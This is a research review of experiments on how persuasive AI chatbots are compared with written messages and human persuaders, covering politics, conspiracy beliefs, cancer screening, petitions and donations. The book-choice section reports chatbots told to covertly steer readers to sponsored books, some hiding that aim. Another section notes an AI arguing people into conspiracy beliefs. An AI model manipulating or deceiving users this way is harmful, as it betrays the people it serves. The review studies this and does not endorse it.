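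The cancer-screening trial, *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*, had 915 participants and found no clear difference between a chatbot and a single AI message in their effect on people's intention to take a stool test. For colonoscopy, the single message was ahead by about one point out of 100. The researchers also checked whether the two formats were equivalent, meaning within 0.2 standard deviations of each other, and could not establish this for either kind of screening, so a modest advantage for the chatbot remains possible. Chatbot users knew they were talking to an AI, while nobody told the readers who had written their message. If that knowledge makes people more sceptical, it could have hidden a benefit of conversation.

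The same paper cites an earlier experiment on HPV vaccination, in which a three-minute chat did no better than three minutes of reading a factsheet.

In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, Havin and Kleinman (2025) asked 200 Hebrew speakers five yes-or-no questions about policy, such as whether to tax food high in saturated fat. Fifty people discussed the questions with a GPT-4 chatbot on the messaging app Telegram, and 50 read an AI-written paragraph on each question. The rest talked with a person or read a person's paragraphs instead. People changed 48 of 250 answers (19.2%) after talking with the chatbot and 46 of 250 (18.4%) after reading the AI's paragraphs.

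Havin and Kleinman consider this strong evidence that the format doesn't matter. But even if all 250 answers in each group were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about seven points. Their measure also counts every changed answer, including changes away from the AI's view. People tended to change their answer after disagreeing with the partner and keep it after agreeing, and conversation seemed to strengthen this tendency. The totals could therefore be equal because the chats persuaded more people while the readers changed more answers at random.

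In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues had 266 Americans consider everyday controversies. Some debated with GPT-4o, which took the side opposite to their own. Others read a statement from the opposing side, then had to reflect for at least ten minutes and could search the web. Opinions changed by 0.12 points more on a five-point scale in the standard chat group than in the reading group, with a margin of error of about 0.34. This measure records the size of the change but not its direction.

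The chatbot's stated position changed much more than people's did, moving by an average of 1.2 points, usually towards the user's view. The text of a printed argument doesn't change in response to its reader. Conversation could therefore make an AI less persuasive if the AI concedes, and an AI instructed to persuade may gain more from conversation than one that is only holding a debate.

### Why the results differ

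The experiments differ in nearly everything that could affect the result.

| Experiment | Model | Topic | Conversation | Text | Information | Chat minus text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 | British political issues | 7 turns, 9 minutes on average | 200 words | Not matched, with more room for it in the chat | +2.94 and +3.60 points out of 100 |
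| Argyle and colleagues | GPT-4 | Immigration, politics in schools | 6 turns | One message | Similar main arguments | No clear difference |
| Walter | GPT-4o | Immigration | Live chat | List of arguments | Same list, but chats covered only part of it | Text ahead by about 0.13 points out of 7, uncertain |
| *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* | GPT-4.1 | Cancer screening | 1,226 words from the chatbot, 6.5 minutes | One message, 3.5 minutes | Not matched | About +1 (stool test) and −1 (colonoscopy) out of 100, uncertain |
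| Havin and Kleinman | GPT-4 | Israeli policy questions | Open-ended chat | Five paragraphs | Similar instructions to the AI | +0.8 percentage points in answers changed, uncertain |
| Jiang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Everyday controversies | At least 10 minutes | One statement, 10 minutes | Readers could search for more | +0.12 points out of 5, uncertain |

The most promising explanation for the differing results is how much information readers got. Talking with an AI had a clear advantage over reading when the text was only 200 words, but no clear advantage when readers got the same main arguments, the full list of arguments or access to the web. In Walter's experiment, readers probably got more information than people who talked with the AI, because a typical chat covered only four of the ten arguments on the list.

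By a rough calculation, extra information could explain all of conversation's advantage in the British experiments when the conversations were most fact-heavy, but probably only part of it in the others. Across those experiments, each extra fact-checkable claim went with about 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, a conversation would need about 10 more claims than the message to account for the 2.94-point advantage, and 12 more to account for the 3.60-point advantage. The average conversation contained only 5.6 claims, but that average includes weaker models. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when the researchers told it to concentrate on facts. The 0.30 figure is only a guide because it comes from comparing different instructions to the AI, which changed more than the number of claims.

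Length alone explains less. The cancer chatbot wrote more than 1,200 words and kept people for three minutes longer than the single message did, without a clear benefit. But the trial wasn't precise enough to rule one out. The single message had an effect of about 13 points on stool-test intentions, so a 41% advantage for the chatbot would have been about 5 points, just within the margin of error. An experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* slowed and shortened the AI's replies, but every participant still had a conversation, so it didn't compare talking with reading.

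The choice of model may affect the size of conversation's advantage, but it explains very little about whether there is one, since GPT-4o appears both in the British experiments and in two of the trials that found no clear difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart, moved British opinions by 8.6 and 11.8 points in conversation, so a model's name is a poor guide to its persuasiveness.

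Topic could matter more. Argyle and colleagues chose two of the most divisive subjects in American politics and always argued against what people already believed. The British experiments covered hundreds of issues, many of them less familiar, and the AI didn't always argue against the participant's view. If conversation is more persuasive by a fixed proportion, its advantage in points is larger and easier to detect when people are easier to persuade. But topic can't be the whole explanation, because the cancer messages had large effects and the chatbot still had no clear advantage.

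Sample size may explain several of the apparent conflicts. With about 84 people in each group, as in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, a simple comparison is likely to detect a difference only if it is at least about 0.43 standard deviations. Walter's groups were large enough to detect a difference of about 0.24. Few researchers would expect conversation to beat a good text by that much. The trial by Argyle and colleagues is therefore the most serious challenge to the British result, and even that trial is compatible with a moderate proportional gain from conversation.

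The experiments support the claim that a conversation persuades people more than a short message does, but give much less support to the claim that it persuades them more than a text containing the same arguments. They also give little support to the popular explanation that an AI persuades people by using background data to tailor its case to them. Giving the AI personal information added only 0.43 points on average in the British experiments, and tailored messages did no better than generic ones in the American experiments. None of the experiments isolated the effect of a different kind of tailoring, answering an objection that somebody has just raised.

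### A meta-analysis of AI and human persuaders

Combining studies could in principle overcome the problem of small samples. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 results from seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders (g = 0.02). When format was analysed by itself, AI's performance relative to humans did not differ reliably between conversations and single messages. After adjusting for the model and the topic, AI did 0.49 standard deviations worse relative to humans in single messages than in conversations.

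This isn't evidence that talking with an AI persuades people more than reading its arguments. AI could do better compared with humans in conversation because people are poor at typing quick replies, even if both would have been more persuasive in a single written message. Every study in the analysis also used only one format. All the results for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 came from single messages, as did all the results on health, so format is hard to separate from model and topic. Hölbling and colleagues warn that a statistical model with so many factors and only 12 results may be fitting noise.

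### Choosing a book with a chatbot

The experiments so far measured opinions and intentions. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) instead had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book they expected to receive. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Participants used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of five recent models.

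In two groups, sponsored books were promoted only by their placement, either at the top of the search results or first in the chatbot's recommendations. In the other three, the chatbot was also instructed to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. One of these three groups saw a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and in another the chatbot was told to hide what it was doing. Detection in the table is the share of the books each person named as promoted that were sponsored, averaged across people. Anyone who noticed no bias counted as zero.

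| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Search, placement only | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement only | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Sponsored choices were 4.4 points higher with a chatbot than with the search page, but the margin of error was about six points, so the interface may have made no difference. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised them by another 34.4 points. Salvi and colleagues conclude that persuasion matters far more than the conversational format.

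That conclusion goes slightly too far, because no group saw persuasive descriptions on a search page. The experiment shows that a persuasive chatbot is much more effective than a neutral one, but not how much of the persuasion would have worked without a conversation. As in the invented campaign to save a wood, responding to people might add little when a source is neutral and much more when it is trying to persuade them.

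The chatbots' methods give some clues about what the missing group would have done. The chatbots wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the alternatives. They also raised doubts about other books or described them flatly, which an ordinary web page could do too, and these two tactics had the strongest associations with choosing a sponsored book. Fitting the sales pitch to what the customer had asked for, which is harder on a fixed page, had a weaker association. But the researchers didn't assign these tactics at random, and a chatbot may have used more of them with customers who were already interested.

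Participants could also give up their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no reliable difference between the groups. The chatbots changed which book people chose without making them noticeably more or less attached to it. When the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups. Choosing between several appealing novels is an easy decision to influence, since people lose little by following the advice.

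Little other evidence shows whether conversation changes behaviour more than text does. The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had no group that read a written appeal, and the researchers warn that earlier comparisons of conversation with static messages, which measured attitudes, may be a poor guide to behaviour. The cancer-screening paper describes a two-week chatbot programme for parents that tripled the number of children who received an HPV vaccine or had an appointment for one, but the comparison group had no programme. Walter asked people to divide $1 with somebody who disagreed with them about immigration. Participants gave away an average of 20 to 25 cents whether they had talked or read, but this measures goodwill towards opponents more than action on a changed opinion.

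### Reading somebody else's conversation

A more decisive test would have one person read another person's conversation. Suppose Anna talks with an AI about a tax on fatty food, and Ben is randomly assigned to read the whole exchange. Ben gets the same facts at the same length and in the same order, but none of the replies responds to him. Steinemann, Iten and colleagues used this yoked design with stories about homelessness, but none of the experiments above includes it.

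In the British figures, a short message moved opinions by about 7 points and a conversation by about 10. If reading other people's conversations also moved opinions by 10 points, the extra length and information would be enough to explain the conversations' advantage. If it moved them by only 7, the extra material would have had no effect on people who only read it.

In that second case, the advantage might come from taking part or from hearing replies that fit one's own doubts. To separate these explanations, a third group could read an AI's conversation with someone who had started from the same opinion and raised the same objection. If the readers changed their opinions as much as the people who talked with the AI, the fit of the arguments would explain the advantage, and a well-chosen leaflet might work as well as a chatbot. If they changed less, something about taking part would matter,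 such as the effort of replying or the sense that somebody is there.

The design has its own difficulties. Ben reads Anna's words too, and may change his mind because he sees her change hers. Removing her half would avoid this but could make the AI's replies hard to follow. An AI could rewrite them as an essay, but then Ben wouldn't read exactly the same words as Anna. He may also skim, since nobody is waiting for his answer. The researchers could make him stay on the page for as long as Anna talked, but holding people's attention may be one of the main ways conversation persuades. Testing some readers with this minimum time and some without it would show how much of conversation's advantage comes from attention.

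## What in a conversation changes attitudes and what changes behaviour

A conversation with an AI offers people facts, friendliness, replies to what they have just typed and perhaps the sense that somebody is there. Researchers can remove one of these while people keep chatting, which holds interactivity roughly constant and shows how much the removed part mattered. They can also test whether what changes people's opinions gets them to act.

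### Slowing an AI down to human speed

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments with a total of 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policy positions, exchanged typed messages with a partner who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

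The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and 19 professional canvassers. The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised on real participants and competed for £1,000 bonuses, but the AI still moved opinions 6.0 points further than they did. It beat the canvassers by 5.9 points, although a typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations at work.

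The AI also wrote much more than the debaters, and much faster, so in the second experiment the researchers added a constrained AI, whose messages they shortened and delayed to match the debaters'. They also gave 43 debaters a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at key moments.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before each message | Effect compared with the unconstrained AI |
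|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | Under 1 second | – |
| Constrained AI | 55 | 92 seconds | −4.2 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | −4.1 points |
| Uncoached debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | −6.0 points |

The unconstrained AI moved opinions by about 14 points compared with the control group, and the limits removed roughly 30% of that effect. The constrained AI was still as persuasive as very skilled debaters who had been coached for the task.

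The researchers assigned participants to the two AIs at random, so the limits almost certainly caused the loss. But the limits changed both length and speed. Someone who waits a minute and a half for every reply may lose interest whatever the reply contains. A slower partner is also less interactive in Steuer's sense, which concerns what people can change in real time.

Participants also rated their partners on scales from 0 to 100. The constrained AI scored about 11.8 points lower than the unconstrained one on both the strength of its arguments and how much people had learned. It scored 6.8 points lower on making people feel understood and 6.4 lower on enjoyment. But participants rated it 7.5 points more human-like.

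The constrained AI seemed more human but persuaded less. Because the limits changed several things at once, this doesn't show whether seeming human makes an AI more persuasive. A loss of 4.2 points would result if seeming more human added 2 points and the other changes took away 6.2, or if seeming more human added nothing and the other changes took away 4.2. The experiment does show that a moderate gain in human-likeness wasn't enough to make up for the AI's other losses. Even that isn't a clean test of perceived mind, because people felt less understood by the partner that seemed more human.

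### How much the number of claims explains

The researchers think the AI was more persuasive because it fit more information into each conversation. They used software to count the fact-checkable claims in the persuaders' messages, and found about 37 per conversation for the unconstrained AI and about 12 for the constrained AI. Across 13 groups of conversations with human or AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved. The relationship was just as strong among the human persuaders alone. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

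Human and AI persuaders differed little in their effect once the researchers controlled for the number of claims. The remaining gap was about one point, and its direction depended on whether the analysis included the constrained AI.

This evidence is partly correlational. The researchers decided who talked to whom and limited the length and speed of one AI's responses, but they did not assign the number of claims each debater made. Debaters who make more claims may also think faster and answer objections better. The 89% figure also describes group averages, which hide most of the differences between participants, so the number of claims in a single conversation would predict that person's change of mind far less well.

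Each additional claim seems to add less persuasion than the one before. In the earlier British experiments that compared conversations with 200-word messages, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, making 25 fewer claims should have reduced the constrained AI's persuasive effect by 7.5 points, but the effect fell by only 4.2. The researchers fitted the relationship on a logarithmic scale, where going from 10 claims to 20 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. The constrained AI made 12 claims instead of 37, a drop of about 1.6 halvings, so if claims explain the whole loss, each doubling added about 2.6 points.

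It is unclear why a larger number of claims should persuade people. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person. If the second explanation is right, an AI that first asked about people's concerns might need fewer claims. People might also take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without thinking them through, as the elaboration likelihood model would predict for inattentive readers.

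Accuracy seems to matter surprisingly little. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims did (an R-squared of 0.75), and people's sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. The AI could talk people into such beliefs as well as out of them. Claim density is therefore better understood as the amount of apparent evidence, whether or not that evidence is true.

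### Removing the evidence

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people described a conspiracy theory they believed and then talked with an AI that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% and was still lower two months later. This was surprising because many psychologists had thought such beliefs met emotional or social needs, and that facts could do little to change them. A stronger test of whether evidence persuades people is to remove it from the conversation.

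Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, then varied the dialogue to find out why it worked. Participants explained their theory and the evidence for it, and an AI turned this into a statement. They rated the statement from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) before and after the conversation. The two experiments had 1,290 and 903 participants, respectively. The table shows the average fall in belief in the groups most relevant to the dialogue's content and format.

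| Version | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dialogue | 10.9 | 14.6 |
| AI informs without trying to persuade | 11.6 | – |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 | – |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 | – |
| AI persuades without facts or reasoning | 3.8 | – |
| One tailored message | – | 11.8 |
| Chat on an unrelated topic | – | 1.4 |

Only the version without facts or reasoning was clearly weaker than the standard dialogue. The AI still told people that their theory was false, but otherwise it mostly used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. For instance, it might ask someone who doubted the official account of 9/11 to think about the victims and the first responders. It built rapport just as well as the standard AI, but averaged only 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

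*Just the facts*, the earlier version of the paper, reported no effect when the counterevidence was removed. In the newer figures, belief still fell by a small but reliable 3.8 points. Some of that fall probably wasn't due to persuasion, since belief also fell by 1.4 points among people in the second experiment who chatted about pets, firefighters or medical care. Stories and sympathy may therefore account for two or three points of the conversations' full effect, and evidence and reasoning for most of the rest.

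The opposite change supports this interpretation. When the researchers told the AI to inform people without trying to persuade them, it built much less rapport but kept nearly all of its factual rebuttals, and belief fell just as far. But the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, more than half of the standard dialogue's effect, so a benefit of a few points from rapport could have gone undetected.

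Removing the facts also removed things such as named sources, precise detail and logical argument. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) object in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that an AI barred from using evidence may simply become a worse conversationalist. The experiment is strong evidence that this combination matters when people hold a mistaken factual belief, but weaker evidence about the effect of facts alone.

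The shorter replies contained about a third fewer claims (18 per conversation instead of 26), yet belief fell at least as much. This is only weak evidence against an effect of claim density. If each doubling of the number of claims adds 2.6 points, as in the political conversations, the missing claims would have reduced the effect by only about 1.5 points, far too little for this experiment to detect. Costello and colleagues suggest that choosing the right evidence may matter more than supplying a lot of it. The number of claims could matter too, since a longer list is more likely to include the right evidence.

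The most direct evidence on interactivity comes from the single message, which had about 79% of the full dialogue's effect (plausible range 58% to 101%), so going back and forth added at most a modest amount. But unlike a leaflet, this message was already a response to the participant, because the AI wrote it after reading their reasons. Nobody in the experiment read a general rebuttal of their theory, so it doesn't show how much of the message's effect came from fitting the argument to the reader.

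*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports an experiment with 789 Americans just after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. Five-turn conversations with a large language model reduced conspiracy beliefs by 0.38 standard deviations compared with the control participants. Some of the controls had read a fact sheet and others had chatted about something irrelevant, so we can't tell from the combined figure how much more the conversations reduced belief than the fact sheet did.

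### Listening well

People who train canvassers often say that listening makes people more open to changing their minds. In earlier face-to-face experiments on immigration, arguments alone didn't change voters' attitudes, but conversations that also included a non-judgmental exchange of personal stories did. Either the stories or the sympathetic listening could have caused the change, since those conversations included both.

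*Listen for a change?* (Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which professional canvassers talked by video with 1,485 people in the United States about unauthorised immigration, for about ten minutes each. To separate the effects of storytelling and listening, the researchers randomly decided whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, independently, whether the canvasser practised high-quality, non-judgmental listening. The invented campaign to save a wood used the same kind of design, but with three variables instead of two.

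The story reduced prejudice and changed views on policy, and these effects lasted at least five weeks. Good listening made people think better of the canvasser and process the conversation more deeply, but it didn't make the story more persuasive.

This result is hard for several theories of interactivity to explain. Sundar's account and the elaboration likelihood model both predict that deeper thought makes a good message more persuasive. People did think harder here, but the message was no more persuasive. The result also counts against the idea that people change their views because they come to like whoever is talking to them.

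The experiment provides little evidence about whether people need to sense a mind at all. Everyone was on a video call with a real person, who was either more or less attentive, so participants presumably had a strong sense of a mind in both cases. A chatbot that doesn't seem to have a mind might still have less influence.

Claim density also cannot fully explain the story's success. The story was about one immigrant and contained few facts to check, yet it changed attitudes for weeks, whereas stories did little to shift conspiracy beliefs in *Just the Facts*. The subject may explain the difference. Evidence can directly correct the false belief that the moon landings were faked, while a person's view of immigrants depends more on sympathy and values. However, the competition between humans and AI gave no sign that human warmth helps persuade people on policy questions. In 71% of the human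 conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

### When telling an AI to use facts backfires

If information persuades people, telling an AI to use plenty of it should make the AI more persuasive. In the earlier British experiments, this instruction made the AI 2.26 points more persuasive than a plain instruction to persuade did. Chen, Kalla and Le used the same prompt in two experiments with a total of 19,145 participants, on raising the US minimum wage and on cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants, and found no clear difference overall.

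The average hid large differences between models. The figures below come from their later experiment, in November 2025, and show the percentage-point effect on a yes-or-no measure of support.

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

The drop for GPT-5 is the most convincing of these differences, because the older GPT-4.1 also did worse with the information prompt in the first experiment (12.7 points instead of 17.1). The gains for Claude and Grok are less certain, because the prompt improved each company's model by less than one point in that experiment.

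To look for an explanation, Chen and colleagues had another AI rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive techniques. Citing sources and numbers was unrelated to how far people's attitudes moved. Calls to action, such as suggesting that someone ring their state representative, had the strongest association with attitude change, and GPT-5 used them unusually often with the plain prompt. Challenging people's arguments was associated with smaller changes. But an AI is more likely to suggest a phone call to someone who is already being persuaded, and to argue with someone who isn't. The associations could therefore arise because people's attitudes affected which techniques the AI used.

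The findings mainly show that an instruction is a crude way to control claim density, not that claim density doesn't matter to persuasion. A model may make plenty of claims without being told to, or follow the instruction so literally that it stops doing other useful things. The topics were also old political disputes on which many Americans have heard the main facts. Measuring how persuasive a model can be therefore takes more than one prompt. GPT-5 would have ranked last of the four models in a test that used only the information prompt and first in one that used only the plain prompt.

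The first of these experiments also contains a rare comparison between responsive text and fixed video. On immigration, some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video of a human advocate, which raised support by 13.5 points compared with an unrelated video. Text conversations with the AI models raised it by 20.3 points. The rival hypothesis predicts that plain text chat would have a larger effect than a recording of a real person, as it did here. However, length is an obvious confound, because a minute of speech contains perhaps 150 words and the chatbots typically wrote 614.

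### What gets people to sign and donate

Hackenburg and colleagues ran petition experiments to test whether the same features of a conversation lead people to act. Their 14,779 participants discussed causes such as protecting trees, electoral reform and the welfare of mother pigs, in conversations averaging seven minutes. These conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

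In the first study, the AI was given two fixed prompts that emphasised information about the issue and a pool of 200 randomly chosen persuasion prompts. The information prompts raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for the random prompts, but their effects on signing were similar, at about 12 and 13 points. Versions of the conversation in which people reported learning more also changed their attitudes more (a correlation of 0.87), but didn't produce more signatures (−0.15).

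The second study compared eight strategies. A combined strategy, which let the AI pick from all the others, raised signing most, by 23.7 points. Implementation intentions, in which people planned when, where and how they would act, raised it by 21.2 points. Commitment escalation, which led people through small statements of agreement towards a pledge, raised it by 20.6 points. Information about the issue raised it least, by 16.2 points.

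Information did lead to action, with a large effect of 16.2 points. But the best strategy for changing opinions had no advantage in getting people to act in either study, and in the second it was at a disadvantage.

Planning when to sign or making a pledge seems to require someone to answer to, which might give a chatbot an advantage over a leaflet. The results are only weak evidence for this, because no group read a written appeal. The effects of all the strategies were also within 7.5 points of one another, including some that a written appeal could use, such as stirring up emotion.

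In the fourth experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Some talked with Claude Opus 4.6 and others with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased them by 6.6 pence. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give, but most of its advantage came from larger gifts.

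The AI did rely on information here, but the researchers told it to explain what individual donations achieve, which is closer to a reason for giving now than to a general case that child poverty matters. They didn't test a constrained AI in this experiment or give the AI any other strategy, so the donations can't show whether it won by supplying more facts. Participants' ratings don't help much either, because they rated the AI above the canvassers on all 14 questions about how it had influenced them, including the emotional ones. This suggests that people who had given money felt generally convinced.

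The petition study found a much smaller effect on donations, about 4.9% of the bonus. The AI's task in that study was to get a signature, and the chance to donate came afterwards. An AI seems to have the most influence on what it asks for.

### What attitude studies can predict about behaviour

Both petition studies found little correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 versions of the conversation in the first study and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few comparisons, a standard calculation puts the true correlation anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5 in the first study and between −0.6 and 0.8 in the second. There may be a moderate relationship that neither study could detect.

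The results for information are more useful than these correlations because they show a specific strategy doing well on one outcome and badly on the other. The weakest strategy for changing opinions raised support for the petition by 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing, yet every strategy raised signing by at least 16 percentage points. If the experiment had measured only attitudes, a method that got roughly one extra person in six to sign would have looked ineffective.

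Part of the explanation is that opinions and actions changed in different people. Attitudes moved mostly among those who hadn't supported the petition, while the additional signatures came mostly from those who already did. Suppose that one chatbot in the campaign to save a wood talks to people who don't care about it, and moves them from 2 to 4 on a seven-point scale. That is only the midpoint, and they don't sign. Another chatbot talks to people who already score 7 and asks them to sign while they're thinking about it. Their opinions can't rise any further, but many of them sign. The first chatbot would look more effective in a study of attitudes, even though the second collected more signatures.

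Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether the limit at the top of the scale could explain the pattern in their data and concluded that it couldn't. Political scientists have long distinguished persuading people from mobilising them, and the AI seems to have persuaded some people and mobilised others.

Most of the evidence about realism and interactivity measures opinions rather than behaviour. In these experiments, video changed opinions slightly more than a transcript did, and conversation changed them 41% to 52% more than a short message. The results give some reason to expect an effect on behaviour, since AI conversations changed both opinions and behaviour on average, but they are a poor guide to which format would lead to more action. A face or a sense of social obligation might make a request harder to refuse even if it adds little to an argument. The talking avatars that changed people's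 simulated product choices without clearly changing their attitudes are consistent with this idea, but there are several other possible explanations.

The same caution applies to claim density. The constrained AI experiment tested how giving an AI less room for information affects opinions. Nobody has shown that the same limits would reduce signatures or donations, and the petition studies are a reason to doubt that any reduction would be as large as the effect on opinions.

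All of these actions took little effort or money, and the donations came out of a bonus that participants had just received. Changing how people vote, eat or spend their own savings may depend much more on what they believe.

### How long the effects last

In September 2026, the researchers who had compared AI with human persuaders invited their participants to rate the same policy positions again. 2,782 people did so, between five and ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (with a margin of error of about 1.5). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

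At the follow-up, the AI kept about 14% of its original effect and the humans about 5%. The elaboration likelihood model implies that opinions formed without much thought should fade faster. If the AI had persuaded people only by overwhelming them with claims, its effect should have faded faster than that of the slower human persuaders, but there was no sign that it did. Both percentages are imprecise, and the researchers hadn't planned the follow-up when they designed the experiments.

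The effect on conspiracy beliefs seems to have lasted better, changing little over two months. This could be because the follow-up was shorter, or because someone who learns why a flag can appear to wave on the moon has a specific fact to remember. People also hear about the minimum wage and immigration constantly, and each new argument may push their opinion back towards where it was.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it people donated. But fading matters less for some actions than for opinions, because a charity keeps the first donation and a signature stays on the petition. A changed opinion about a candidate affects the vote only if it lasts until polling day.

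## Experiments that change who people think they are talking to

The experiments with voices, faces and slower replies all changed something that people could see, hear or read. To test apparent agency more cleanly, researchers can leave the messages alone and change only what people believe about their source. Two people might chat with the same program, for instance, while one of them thinks that a human being is typing. Realism and interactivity are then the same for both. (The conversations can still drift apart, because someone who expects a machine may write differently and so get different replies.)

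### Avatars and agents

In most of the older experiments, researchers told people that a virtual figure was either an avatar, controlled by a person, or an agent, controlled by a computer. Fox, Ahn and colleagues (2015), in *Avatars Versus Agents*, combined such experiments and found that avatars had more social influence. According to Nowak and Fox's summary, figures had more influence if people believed a human controlled them, and also if a human really did. The gap was wider when people were competing or cooperating than in neutral tasks, according to *The impact of self-avatars on trust and collaboration in shared virtual environments*.

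The threshold model predicts this advantage for avatars. However, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, object that Fox and colleagues treated impressions, feelings, task performance and bodily reactions as a single outcome, "social influence". Some experiments have found, for example, that people become more physiologically aroused when they think their partner is human, but this could happen without them changing their minds.

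In 2007 Rosanna Guadagno and colleagues studied persuasion by independently varying who people believed controlled a figure and how realistically it behaved. Nowak and Fox cite this work as evidence that more humanlike figures can be more persuasive, and that people are more easily persuaded by figures similar to themselves. Neither finding isolates the effect of who people believed was in control. Realistic behaviour can also make a figure seem more attentive, and so increase its apparent agency as well as its realism.

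In an earlier experiment that varied both belief and appearance, Nowak told 134 students that they were interacting with either a human or a bot, and represented the other party with a very humanlike image, a less humanlike image or no image. Students found the other party more credible and likeable with the very humanlike image than with the less humanlike one, but no image worked as well as the very humanlike one. A less humanlike image may therefore be worse than none, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each step towards realism adds credibility.

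Felnhofer, Knaust and colleagues looked only at immersive virtual reality in a 2023 meta-analysis of 20 studies with 911 participants. People who believed a person controlled a virtual figure felt more strongly that somebody was there with them (g = 0.65) and judged the figure more favourably (g = 0.30). Their behaviour towards it did not differ detectably. The studies averaged about 46 participants, so even the combined data could have missed a small difference in behaviour.

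Felnhofer and colleagues conclude that believing a person is in control affects deliberate social responses but not automatic ones. The much larger synthesis by Zhou and colleagues gives some reason to doubt whether the effects divide this way. They found 162 studies comparing human partners with computer partners of equal ability, including robots and chatbots as well as virtual figures, and could combine the results of 146. They also analysed 23 outcomes separately. The table shows differences in standard deviations, with negative numbers meaning a weaker response to the computer partner.

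| Response to the partner | Computer minus human (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Believing it can act intentionally | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 |
| Prosocial behaviour, such as sharing money | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
| Rating it as competent | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 |
| Moral engagement, such as feeling guilty | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 |
| Liking it | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 |
| Feeling that somebody is there | −0.28 | −0.52 to −0.05 |
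| Saying that one trusts it | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
| Relying on it or taking a risk on it | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Social alignment, including taking its advice | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.09 |

People relied on human and computer partners about equally when the outcome was uncertain, but there was a large difference in how much money they shared with each. Both behaviours are usually deliberate, so the distinction between what people do for a partner and what they do on the partner's advice fits the pattern better than whether the behaviour is deliberate. People seem to be less considerate towards a machine but no less willing to follow its advice.

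The result for prosocial behaviour is easy to misread for the same reason. It includes dictator games, in which one player alone decides how to divide some money with another. Keeping all the money is reasonable if the other player is a computer, which has no use for it. But when a computer asks for a donation to charity, the same people benefit as if a human had asked, so the dictator games don't show that the computer's appeal would fail.

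None of the 23 outcomes is attitude change. Social alignment comes closest, but it combines taking advice with copying a partner's movements and choosing how far away to stand. The category average rules out a disadvantage for computers of more than about 0.1 standard deviations, but there could still be a difference in taking advice alone.

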